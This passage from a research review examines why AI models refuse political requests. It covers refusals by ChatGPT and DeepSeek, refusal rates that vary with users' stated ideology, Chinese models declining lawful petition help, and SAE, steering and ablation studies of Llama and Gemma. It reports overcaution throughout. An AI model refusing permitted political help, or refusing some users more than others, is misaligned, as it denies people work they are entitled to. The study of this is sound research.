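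GPT-4.1 most often refused articles related to Joe Biden, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. In 69.8 percent of all its refusals, it cited the length of the text, although the team had already retried such articles with only the first 19,000 characters. Length can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4.1 also called an article on the Uyghurs too long but repeated a longer article more than 380 times. Still, articles about recent presidents tend to be long and to include many events from after a model's training, which was another reason GPT-4.1 gave for refusing. Its frequent refusals of articles related to Biden may therefore have less to do with politics than it appears.

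GPT-5 rarely gave length as a reason for refusing. It declined to repeat an article on ethnic stereotypes because of its content about protected groups, and one on the "Weinstein effect" because the allegations might be defamatory, reasons that have little to do with political leaning.

### Blocks from outside the model

The ChatGPT website can withhold an answer even when the model doesn't refuse. Earlier research cited by Dai and colleagues suggests that the website checks both the prompt and the reply with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. In Dai and colleagues' data, 81.5 percent of the endpoint's flags were for violence. It flagged an account of the car crash that killed Biden's first wife and daughter, as well as many descriptions of police dramas. Chinese sensitive topics ranked first among the topics it flagged, but mainly for violence, so the ranking is poor evidence that OpenAI protects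 the Chinese government from criticism.

With DeepSeek, the two kinds of refusal are harder to separate. Many of its refusals were an error message, "Content Exists Risk", with no reply from the model. This was the usual form in Chinese and probably comes from a filter on the company's servers. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested nineteen models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, likewise attributes part of two Chinese labs' low compliance to censorship by the provider. The difference matters to anyone who downloads an open model, because the weights include trained refusals but not the server's filter.

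These counts exclude responses in which a model doesn't refuse but silently fails to do what the user asked. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat an article about Taiwan, but by April it produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes started repeating an article and then stopped partway. A model's refusal count can therefore fall even when it still doesn't do what users ask, which may explain some of the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

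### What changed over the summer

The clearest change came from a new version of the moderation endpoint. The July 2024 version flagged 12 of 3,774 entries (some articles count under several topics), while its successor flagged 90, and its results then hardly changed all summer.

Changes in the models' refusal rates over time are less certain. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent a few days later. Dai and colleagues note that Gaza ceasefire talks and a Texas bill on abortion pills were in the news at the time, but they call the connection speculative, and OpenAI announced no change of policy.

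These percentages also rest on very few articles. The 20 percent for abortion was two pages, and the 60 percent for Israel was probably about six. The team normally sent each page once per run, so chance could play a large part. If GPT-4.1 had a steady 40 percent chance of refusing each of ten pages, it would refuse two or fewer in one run and six or more in the next about 3 percent of the time. The team tracked 421 topics, so swings this large could appear in some of them by chance.

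When several prompts were each repeated 100 times to check the abortion result, GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in any scheduled run. The repeats confirm that GPT-4.1 was refusing abortion articles in September, but they don't show how often it would have done so in August, because nobody ran the same repeats then.

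### The developer's country

Other Chinese models besides DeepSeek also refuse many political questions. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of them and the Western ones 0 to 3 percent. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese models aren't just more cautious about everything. The Russian chatbots in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian about political figures, though that study sometimes counted a reply as a refusal when the model didn't know who the person was.

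Differences between countries are hard to interpret when only a few models represent each one. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese and four American models on harmful requests. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 points wider for political requests than for others, but shuffling the country labels produced a difference at least that large 24 percent of the time. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the difference from 18.4 points to −0.9.

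Their second experiment is much more convincing because it compares each model with itself. The team wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
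|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the prompt named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed to official channels.

The American models also refused more when the setting was China, though the effect was far smaller than in the Chinese models. Chinese regulation can't explain this increase, because it doesn't cover the American models' developers. Nearly all of the American models' refusals were of requests to organise people. These models may have learned that protest is dangerous in China, or picked up the same associations from their training data.

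Chinese models refused 53.7 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 41.7 percent of requests to express opposition to it without organising anyone, so criticism of the government wasn't the main trigger for refusals. Sorting requests only into pro- and anti-government would hide this pattern.

When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign settings shrank from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models deflected more often (in 23 percent of replies, compared with 2 percent in English). Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap again, but not to its English size.

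### When the user supplies a biography

*Framing the Narrative* tests how political signals from the user affect a model's answers. Its main analysis covers ten models and ten topics, including abortion, climate policy and the war in Gaza. The questions are set in the United States, Britain or Australia and cover 23 combinations of topic and country. The neutral versions of the questions come from national election surveys.

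The researchers varied the political signal by swapping one loaded term for another, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", building a political premise into the question, or putting a short biography of the user before it. On a five-point scale, opposing terms moved a model's answers 0.74 points apart on average, and opposing premises moved them 1.14 points apart. Changing the terms alone reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of pairs for open models and 4.2 percent for closed ones.

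A typical biography begins "I am a Black man in my 40s" and then states the user's education and ideology. Combining five attributes (ideology, race, gender, age and education) gave 2,700 profiles. Ideology had by far the largest effect on the answers. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B).

It also affected whether some models answered at all. The next table gives refusal rates on the first attempt. The other open models with full biography data refused less than 1 percent of the time.

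| Model | All users | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative | Most-refused topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% | Gaza, 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% | Abortion, 72% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% | Abortion, 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | – | – | – | Abortion, 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | – | – | – | Abortion, 17% |

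For Gemini and GPT-6 Luna, no attribute changed the refusal rate by as much as 5 points. The other three models refused conservatives more often than liberals on the same survey questions. Llama 3.1 refused neutral users about as often as conservatives, so the gap came mainly from its greater readiness to answer liberals. Claude Haiku refused neutral users least, so stating either ideology raised its refusal rate, and stating a conservative one raised it more.

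In Timoneda's audit, when users revealed a view on abortion instead of stating an ideology, Claude Opus 4.8 refused strongly liberal users more often than strongly conservative ones. The direction of the difference in refusals therefore doesn't hold generally across these companies' models.

Llama 3.1 refused 43 percent of Indigenous users and between 25 and 31 percent of every other racial group. But its successor, Llama 4 Scout, refused white users most (11.9 percent), as did Claude Haiku (22.0 percent). How a user reveals an identity may also matter. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Gemma-3-12B refused the same prompts much more often when a profile stated the user's identity than when only the user's dialect suggested it.

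A biography doesn't necessarily cause the refusals that follow it. Without a biography, Llama 3.1 gave usable answers to 70 percent of the survey questions, so it failed to answer about as often as it refused when given a biography. Claude Haiku answered 92 percent without a biography, which suggests that biographies made it more reluctant to answer. These baselines are based on only about 120 questions.

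The researchers repeated each failed biography prompt up to five times. GPT-6 Luna then answered almost all of them, so its refusals were mostly due to chance. Llama 4 Scout still gave no usable answer to about 7 percent of all biography prompts, nearly as many as it had refused at first.

Gemini's refusal rate in the table is low only because of how the study defines a refusal. After retries, 41 percent of its biography prompts still had no usable rating, mostly because it wrote an overview of the issue without choosing a number. This happened more often with conservative users (47 percent) than with liberal ones (37 percent). If overviews counted as refusals, Gemini would have the highest refusal rate of the five models.

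### ChatGPT in 2024

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), an older study, found a more symmetrical pattern. Simulated users introduced themselves to GPT-3.5 and then asked for one-sided political arguments or proposals. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal.

| Request | Liberal user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 40% refused | 68% refused |
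| Right-leaning | 76% refused | 44% refused |

Averaged over the two kinds of request, GPT-3.5 refused liberals 58 percent of the time and conservatives 56 percent. Refusals depended on whether the request matched the user's politics. The survey questions in *Framing the Narrative* are politically neutral, so they can't match a user's politics, and the two results don't contradict each other.

GPT-3.5 also responded to indirect signs of ideology. Li and colleagues compared each user's pattern of refusals with those of openly liberal and openly conservative users. Older, male and white users had patterns closer to the conservative one than younger, female and Black users did. The same was true of American football fans: the more conservative a team's fans are, the closer their pattern tended to be to the conservative one (a correlation of 0.42).

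The high percentages are poor estimates of how often ChatGPT refused ordinary users, because the team kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some of 22 trial users and answered for others. This excluded every request the model always answered. Each identity had only five biographies. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and they were often stereotyped. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the design is still useful because it varies the politics of the user and the request separately.

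### Divisive topics, protected groups and national politics

A topic's divisiveness may contribute to refusals, but the models differ too much for it to be the main explanation. Gun control and climate policy both split American parties sharply, yet both Llama models rarely refused questions about climate and refused questions about gun control far less often than those about abortion or Gaza. Claude Haiku refused 72 percent of questions on abortion but only 4.5 percent on Gaza and 2.5 percent on Ukraine.

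A link to protected groups could explain some refusals, such as Llama 3.1's on Indigenous rights, but not its frequent refusals on Ukraine. It also doesn't fit well with how refusals vary by persona. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues assigned demographic personas to models, the models refused 14.7 percent of the time with a Black persona and 12.3 percent with a white one, compared with 8.3 percent for a Muslim and 4.3 percent for a man. Mentioning race at all seems to matter more than whether the group is a minority. The task also mattered, since the models refused 14.7 percent of requests to rate offensiveness and only 1.4 percent of logic questions.

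The developer's country is the best-supported explanation for refusals, but only on Chinese politics. It can't explain why Claude, Llama and GPT, all developed by American companies, differ so much in their refusals on abortion.

Comparing refusal rates between studies doesn't help to choose among these explanations, because the studies used different kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave null replies to 6 percent of Kabir's abortion questions. In *Framing the Narrative*, it refused 46 percent of abortion questions from white users and 60 percent of those from Indigenous users. Kabir asked for A or B and usually assigned a role or supplied arguments, while *Framing the Narrative* asked for a number from 1 to 5. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused abortion prompts that didn't ask for its view, objecting to medical details in an article.

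The topics within a single study usually differ in more than one way. Questions about Gaza, for example, involve religion, ethnicity, war and a divided public all at once. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the place names. A similar test of divisiveness could describe the same invented policy to a model as either widely accepted or bitterly disputed, then ask for the same help with it.

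## Whether a refusal shows a rule or an inability

A model that refuses to play a conservative may be following a rule, or it may be unable to play one. Developers need to know which, because they can relax a rule fairly easily but may need new training data to fix an inability. Kabir and colleagues argue that some refusals come from a poor grasp of politics, and that a model with this weakness only looks safer than one that answers. Other refusals may have causes unrelated to the model's politics, such as a steering vector that damaged the output or test wording that triggered a stock reply.

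### Four explanations

Developers reward chat models for withholding political opinions. A model may apply this neutrality too widely and decline a role-play that its developer's rules would permit. This explains well why some models refuse even when they plainly have knowledge of the subject, as Claude Haiku 5.5 does on abortion. It also explains why many refusals are stock phrases about being an AI. But neutrality should apply to both sides, so a difference in refusals between conservative and liberal requests needs a further explanation. For example, safety training may have led the model to associate conservative views on some topics with hate speech.

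Kabir and colleagues favour the explanation that the model refuses because it lacks political concepts. To answer as a conservative, a model has to infer what a conservative would think about the question, and a phrase like "traditional family structures" helps only if the model can connect it to that question. A model that can't may fall back on a generic refusal. This would explain why Llama had trouble with the conservative role under both prompts and vectors, and less trouble with the liberal role, which is close to its default. The explanation is weakest in assuming that the model would fall back on a refusal, because a model that can't infer the answer in an A-or-B test can guess.

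Damage from the steering vector could explain the null replies in steering experiments. A large vector pushes activations outside their normal range, and the first token may then be neither A nor B. Llama's null replies became more common as Kabir's multiplier grew. Another team steered the same model to the right in English, with different vectors and a different question format, and got no unusable answers. But such damage can't explain refusals that follow an ordinary persona prompt.

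The wording of the test could matter in either kind of experiment. In the persona prompts, Kabir first tells the model that it is no longer an AI, then asks for its "personal views" as a single letter. A model trained to present both sides can't do that in one letter, so any balanced answer it writes counts as null. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam similarly argues that forced-choice questionnaires rule out balance and may create some of the left-leaning bias that other studies report.

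These causes can also combine. A norm of neutrality might have little effect until a prompt asks for personal views.

### The evidence for missing concepts

Kabir and colleagues looked for political concepts using two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one for layer 14 of Llama and one for layer 20 of Gemma, each with about 131,000 features. They recorded every feature that was active on any of the 126 test questions, ignoring the marker at the start of the text. They then used the 874 training questions to find features that were more strongly or more often active with one answer than with the other.

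| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on the test questions | 18,458 | 4,412 |
| Features stronger with the chosen answer | 334 | 167 |
| Features more often active with the chosen answer | 368 | 157 |
| Features kept for further tests | 71 | 16 |

On an average question, Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features as Llama. This count includes every active feature, although the paper's abstract calls them "distinct political features". Some of them probably respond to punctuation or to the multiple-choice format. The number of features that distinguish the two answers is a better measure of political content, and Gemma has only about twice as many of those as Llama.

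The abstract of the paper's first version linked low steerability to more features, but the results showed that Gemma, the easier model to steer, had more. The second version corrected this.

To judge the quality of the features, the team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the features' descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. The model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each question's features fitted a single theme. The ratings for Llama's features clustered around 2. Those for Gemma's were higher on average, with many between 3 and 5.

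GPT-4o-mini also tried to identify each question's topic from the feature descriptions. In 69 percent of cases for Llama and 39 percent for Gemma, it gave the highest confidence rating but named no topic. Gemma's advantage was that GPT-4o-mini could name a topic from its features far more often. When it did name one, it was right about equally often for both models, 13 times out of 20 with Llama's features and 149 times out of 212 with Gemma's.

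This evidence has several problems. The prompt for the topic test included the question, with an instruction to ignore it. The published results for Gemma include 42 items on military spending, although the full set of 1,000 questions has only about ten. The evaluator labelled 34 of those 42 items as social welfare, yet the paper's text lists them as successes. The ratings also depend on how well Neuronpedia's descriptions capture each model's features, which could differ between the two SAEs.

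The team also tested how much each feature could influence the model's output. They amplified each feature after the neutral words "In my opinion," and calculated a score from the change in next-token probabilities. Gemma's highest score was 0.88 and Llama's was 0.25, which the team takes as a sign that Gemma's features are better. But Llama's average score was higher, at 0.018 compared with Gemma's 0.002.

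Gemma's published average can't be the average score of the 71 features the team kept. If one of the 71 scores is 0.88 and none is negative, the average must be at least 0.88 / 71 = 0.012, about five times the published figure. The published scores must either cover a larger set of features or contain an error.

### Whether the two SAEs are comparable

The number of active features depends heavily on how researchers build an SAE. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of Kabir's Gemma model, activate an average of 19, 38, 75, 155, 326 or 626 features, depending on the sparsity setting. The language model is the same each time, so differences in what the model knows can't explain this 33-fold range.

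Kabir and colleagues' Llama SAE comes from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) and was designed to activate about 50 features per token. Their Gemma SAE comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which includes several SAEs with different sparsity settings for each layer. Kabir and colleagues identify the Gemma SAE only by its layer and size. If they used one of the less sparse versions, that alone could account for much of the 7.3-fold gap.

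Gemma's lead in active features is 7.3-fold on an average question but only 4.2-fold across all the questions together. A typical Gemma feature must therefore have been active on about 1.7 times as many questions as a typical Llama feature (7.3 / 4.2). This pattern would appear if Gemma's SAE were less sparse and counted weaker signals as active, but a real difference between the models could also produce it.

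Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs depend on their training data, but call the comparison largely controlled because both SAEs have the same number of features and learned from similar text. They name the Pile, a public text collection, as the source for Gemma's SAE, but Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs on text like that in the first Gemma model's pretraining data and used the Pile only for testing. The other SAE comes from He and colleagues, who used another collection, SlimPajama. If one of these sources contains more political writing, the SAE trained on it may have learned more political features.

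The SAEs may also differ in how well they fit the chat models. He et al. trained theirs only on the base version of Llama, while Lieberum et al. also trained some on the chat version of Gemma, including one for layer 20. Kabir mentions the lack of SAEs trained on the chat model only for Llama, which suggests the team used the chat-trained SAEs for Gemma.

This mismatch is probably a smaller problem than the sparsity setting. He et al. tested their SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 4,000 chat histories, and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. A test on ordinary conversations could still miss features that matter mainly when a model takes on a political role.

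A simple control would be to count active features on questions about cooking or car repair. If Gemma also has seven times as many on those questions, the difference isn't specific to politics.

### Removing 71 features from Gemma

Kabir and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from ablation. They set the 71 selected features to zero in Gemma and repeated the questions with arguments in the prompt. Before the ablation, the null rate was at most 3 percent on any topic. The table shows the rates after ablation, as labelled on their chart, and the unaltered Llama model's rates where reported.

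| Topic | Gemma after ablation | Llama, unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 17% | 6% |
| Political and ideological stances | 13% | – |
| Corporate regulation | 11% | – |
| Gun control | 11% | – |
| Tax policy | 10% | – |
| Social welfare and poverty | 9% | 0% |
| Military spending | 9% | 4% |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 8% | 22% |
| Social equality and civil rights | 8% | 4% |
| Immigration and refugees | 8% | 4% |
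| Traditional values and gender roles | 4% | 16% |
| Climate and environment | 2% | 2% |
| Healthcare | 1% | 1% |

The average after ablation, weighted by the number of questions on each topic, is about 9 percent. This is a clear rise from almost zero, but Gemma still answered about nine questions in ten. Some topic rates are also very uncertain. Gun control and corporate regulation, for example, probably have only three test questions each.

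The team concludes that the altered Gemma behaves like Llama, but the topics don't match. Llama gave null replies most often on LGBTQ+ rights and gender roles, where the altered Gemma's null rate was below its average. Across the nine topics with figures for both models, the correlation between their null rates is only 0.05. If a shortage of political concepts caused the refusals in both models, one might expect them to have trouble with more of the same topics, though they could lack different concepts.

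The larger problem is that Kabir and colleagues don't report a control. Zeroing any 71 features active on these questions might make Gemma less able to follow the instruction to answer A or B. They say some null replies were failures to follow instructions, and that the ablation may have removed a more general ability in those cases. They describe these failures as less frequent than generic safety replies, but don't give separate rates.

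The ablation also seems a poor way to imitate a model that lacks conservative concepts, because it probably removed mostly features associated with liberal answers. The selection rule favours features that are more active with the "positive" answers, and positive steering in this study means liberal steering. Ablating the liberal and conservative features separately, and testing each ablated model with a liberal and a conservative persona, would show whether a model refuses to take the side whose features are missing.

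Even with these controls, the experiment would show only that losing political features can make Gemma refuse. Llama could still be refusing for another reason.

### What Llama knows about party politics

Llama's activations contain a great deal of information about party. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam probed the same chat model that Kabir studied. In cross-validation, which tests a probe on tweets it wasn't trained on, the layer 18 probe separated the two parties' tweets with an AUC of 0.935. An SAE limited to 64 active features per tweet kept most of this information, with an AUC of 0.911.

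The five political features that Tam found in this SAE were among the ten with the most weight in predicting party. The 30 tweets that most strongly activated the anti-Biden feature were all Republican, on subjects such as the tax authority, immigration and energy. Kabir and colleagues found few coherent political features in Llama, but they used an SAE trained on general web text and other documents. Tam trained one on tweets from Congress, which made it much more likely to learn political distinctions.

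A model that can recognise a party may not be able to speak for it. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from tweets with no political signal, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus". But the probe extracted more information about the author's party from the activations than the model gave in its answers.

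The steered text is better evidence of ability. Asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when Tam steered it to the left. Steered to the right, it recommended Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa and emphasised their low costs. Asked about the American Dream, it discussed the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered in one direction and a conservative podcast when steered in the other. These answers draw on fairly detailed associations with each side. Tam mentions no refusals among the 150 political prompts, but many of them were unfinished sentences, which leave less room to refuse than direct questions do.

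These results make it unlikely that Llama lacks conservative concepts in general. They are weaker evidence about LGBTQ+ rights and gender roles, the topics on which Kabir got the most null replies from Llama, because none of Tam's published examples covers them.

### What training changes

*The Neutral Mask* examines whether neutrality comes from post-training. Tam gave the same 84 unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and compared their scores along the party direction.

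| Measure | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest party score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different SAE features active | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy features | Active on some prompts | Inactive on every prompt |

The base version's scores span a range more than four times as wide as the chat version's, and its text is much more partisan. The base version completed "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people, and wrote that access to abortion should be "a right, not a privilege". The chat version described Medicare for All in neutral terms and called abortion a complex and sensitive topic before summarising arguments. The model could therefore write in a conservative voice on at least some issues before Meta trained it to be an assistant.

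Tam then steered both versions with individual SAE features on 12 prompts. When Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat version gave an official-sounding description of their aims. With a feature for progressive advocacy, the base version called the same programmes a moral imperative, and the chat version changed its framing only slightly.

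Tam attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training that uses people's preferences between replies. On this account, RLHF leaves the model's knowledge of partisanship in place but stops that knowledge from affecting what the model writes. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of RLHF because the chat version also went through the other steps of post-training.

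"Cuts" is also too strong, because Tam's earlier study got clearly partisan text from the chat version by steering it along the full party direction. Steering with individual features was much weaker. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the party score by 1.46, compared with 12 for the full direction. The chat version may resist only weak steering.

Tam trained the party direction on the chat version and cautions that the base version's scores may not have a clear political meaning. The top of the base version's range, 1.253, comes from a single sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation. But the standard deviation, which depends less on a single extreme, also fell by more than a factor of three, so the narrowing along this direction is real.

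Formatting could still explain some of it. Developers mark the start and end of a user's message with special tokens, so a chat model normally gets the same tokens just before every reply. If Tam used this format for the chat version and recorded activations at the last token, that token would be identical each time, which would tend to make the activations look alike. The paper doesn't say whether Tam used this format, but many of the chat version's replies restart the sentence instead of continuing it, as an assistant would when answering a user.

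The chat version's most important active feature also fits this possibility. It contributed most to the party score on 83 of the 84 prompts, and the tweets that activate it most strongly have a formal style, with numbered points and cited statistics. Tam interprets it as a sign of the structured style that training encourages. It could equally be a sign that the model is about to begin an assistant's reply.

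The chat version still has the five policy features. Tam found them by running tweets from members of Congress through that model, and they were active on many of the tweets. The 84 short sentences didn't activate them, perhaps because the model was preparing a neutral answer.

### Whether neutrality training explains Llama's few features

Kabir and colleagues counted features only in chat models. If they had tested the base version of Llama, they might have found many more, as Tam did. Neutrality training could then explain a low count in the chat version, and Llama might refuse because of that training even though it has the concepts it needs.

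This argument has two problems. First, Gemma is also a chat model, so Meta's training would have to reduce the number of active features much more than Google's did, and neither study compares base and chat versions of Gemma. Second, the two studies measure different things. Tam's SAE activates exactly 64 features on every prompt, so the drop from 706 to 244 means that the chat version reused the same features across prompts, whereas Kabir's 7.3-fold gap is in the number of features active on a single question. Llama might reuse features from one token to the next within a question, which would explain part of that gap, but different SAE settings are a more likely cause of most of it.

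Tam's results also concern balanced answers more than refusals. The chat version had no instruction to play a conservative, and summarizing both sides was a reasonable response to its prompts. The results are evidence that Llama has a trained habit of neutrality, but they don't show that this habit is strong enough to override a persona.

Research on how models represent refusal internally could help link refusals to their causes. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless requests when the model was told to decline everything. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a small Qwen model, the activations behind the two kinds of refusal differed substantially, and those for harmless requests had a more complex structure. Similar wording can therefore come from different internal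 processes.

Researchers could record Llama's activations when it declines a conservative persona and check whether they more closely resemble its activations when it refuses a harmful request or when it can't answer a question. A close match with refusals of harmful requests would suggest that safety training is involved, especially if refusals of liberal personas didn't match as well. It wouldn't rule out an inability, because a model that can't work out an answer might give the same safety reply. If the activations didn't match, a trained rule would still be possible, since a model could represent political neutrality separately from harm.

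### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The four explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers could run on open models today.

| Explanation | Base version writes conservative text | Reworded persona | Open-ended task | Control vectors and ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained norm | Well, while the chat version hedges | Refusals continue | Refusals or both-sides answers | Few refusals |
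| Missing concepts | Badly | Refusals fall only if the persona supplies the position | Vague or inaccurate text | Few refusals unless political features are missing |
| Vector damage | Well, without a vector | No refusals without a vector | Good text without a vector | As many failures as with the political vector |
| Test wording | Well | Refusals fall sharply | Good conservative text | Few refusals |

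A comparison of base and chat versions should include both Llama and Gemma and give every model the same unfinished text to continue, without chat formatting. Repeating the test on the chat versions with chat formatting would show how much the formatting affects their responses. The most important topics to cover are LGBTQ+ rights and gender roles. If the base version of Llama writes a competent conservative argument on these topics and the chat version declines, post-training is the likely cause of the refusal.

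Rewording the persona takes less effort. Researchers could remove the line about no longer being an AI, replace "your personal views" with "this person's views", and test each change separately. They should also ask Llama which answer a typical conservative would choose, without asking it to play one. If Llama identifies the conservative answer correctly but refuses to give it in character, a lack of concepts can't explain the refusal. A persona that states the required position outright would also test this explanation, because it supplies what the model supposedly lacks.

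Kabir's arguments already supply some of this content. Adding them roughly halved Llama's null rate under Steering Target Atoms but raised it slightly under contrastive activation addition.

These tests need many more questions on the sensitive topics than Kabir's test set has. It probably has about six on LGBTQ+ rights. If a new wording reduced the null rate on that topic from 22 to 11 percent, researchers would need about 175 separate questions for each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

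Control ablations would need sets of 71 non-political features that are about as active as the political ones. Repeating the ablation with many such sets would show how often Gemma refuses after losing 71 features unrelated to politics. Researchers should also run Gemma with the SAE's rebuilt activations and nothing removed, because an SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly and the errors alone could change some answers. Asking the ablated model about non-political subjects would show whether the damage extends beyond politics. For steering vectors, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length, with refusals and broken text counted separately.

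Open-ended tasks would not require a single-letter answer. For each question where Llama had given a null answer, researchers could ask it to write a conservative speech, letter to a newspaper and debate reply, along with liberal versions for comparison. Conservative and liberal readers who didn't know which model wrote each text could then judge whether it represents their side accurately. A fluent speech that conservatives judged accurate would show that the null answer to the same question didn't come from a lack of concepts.
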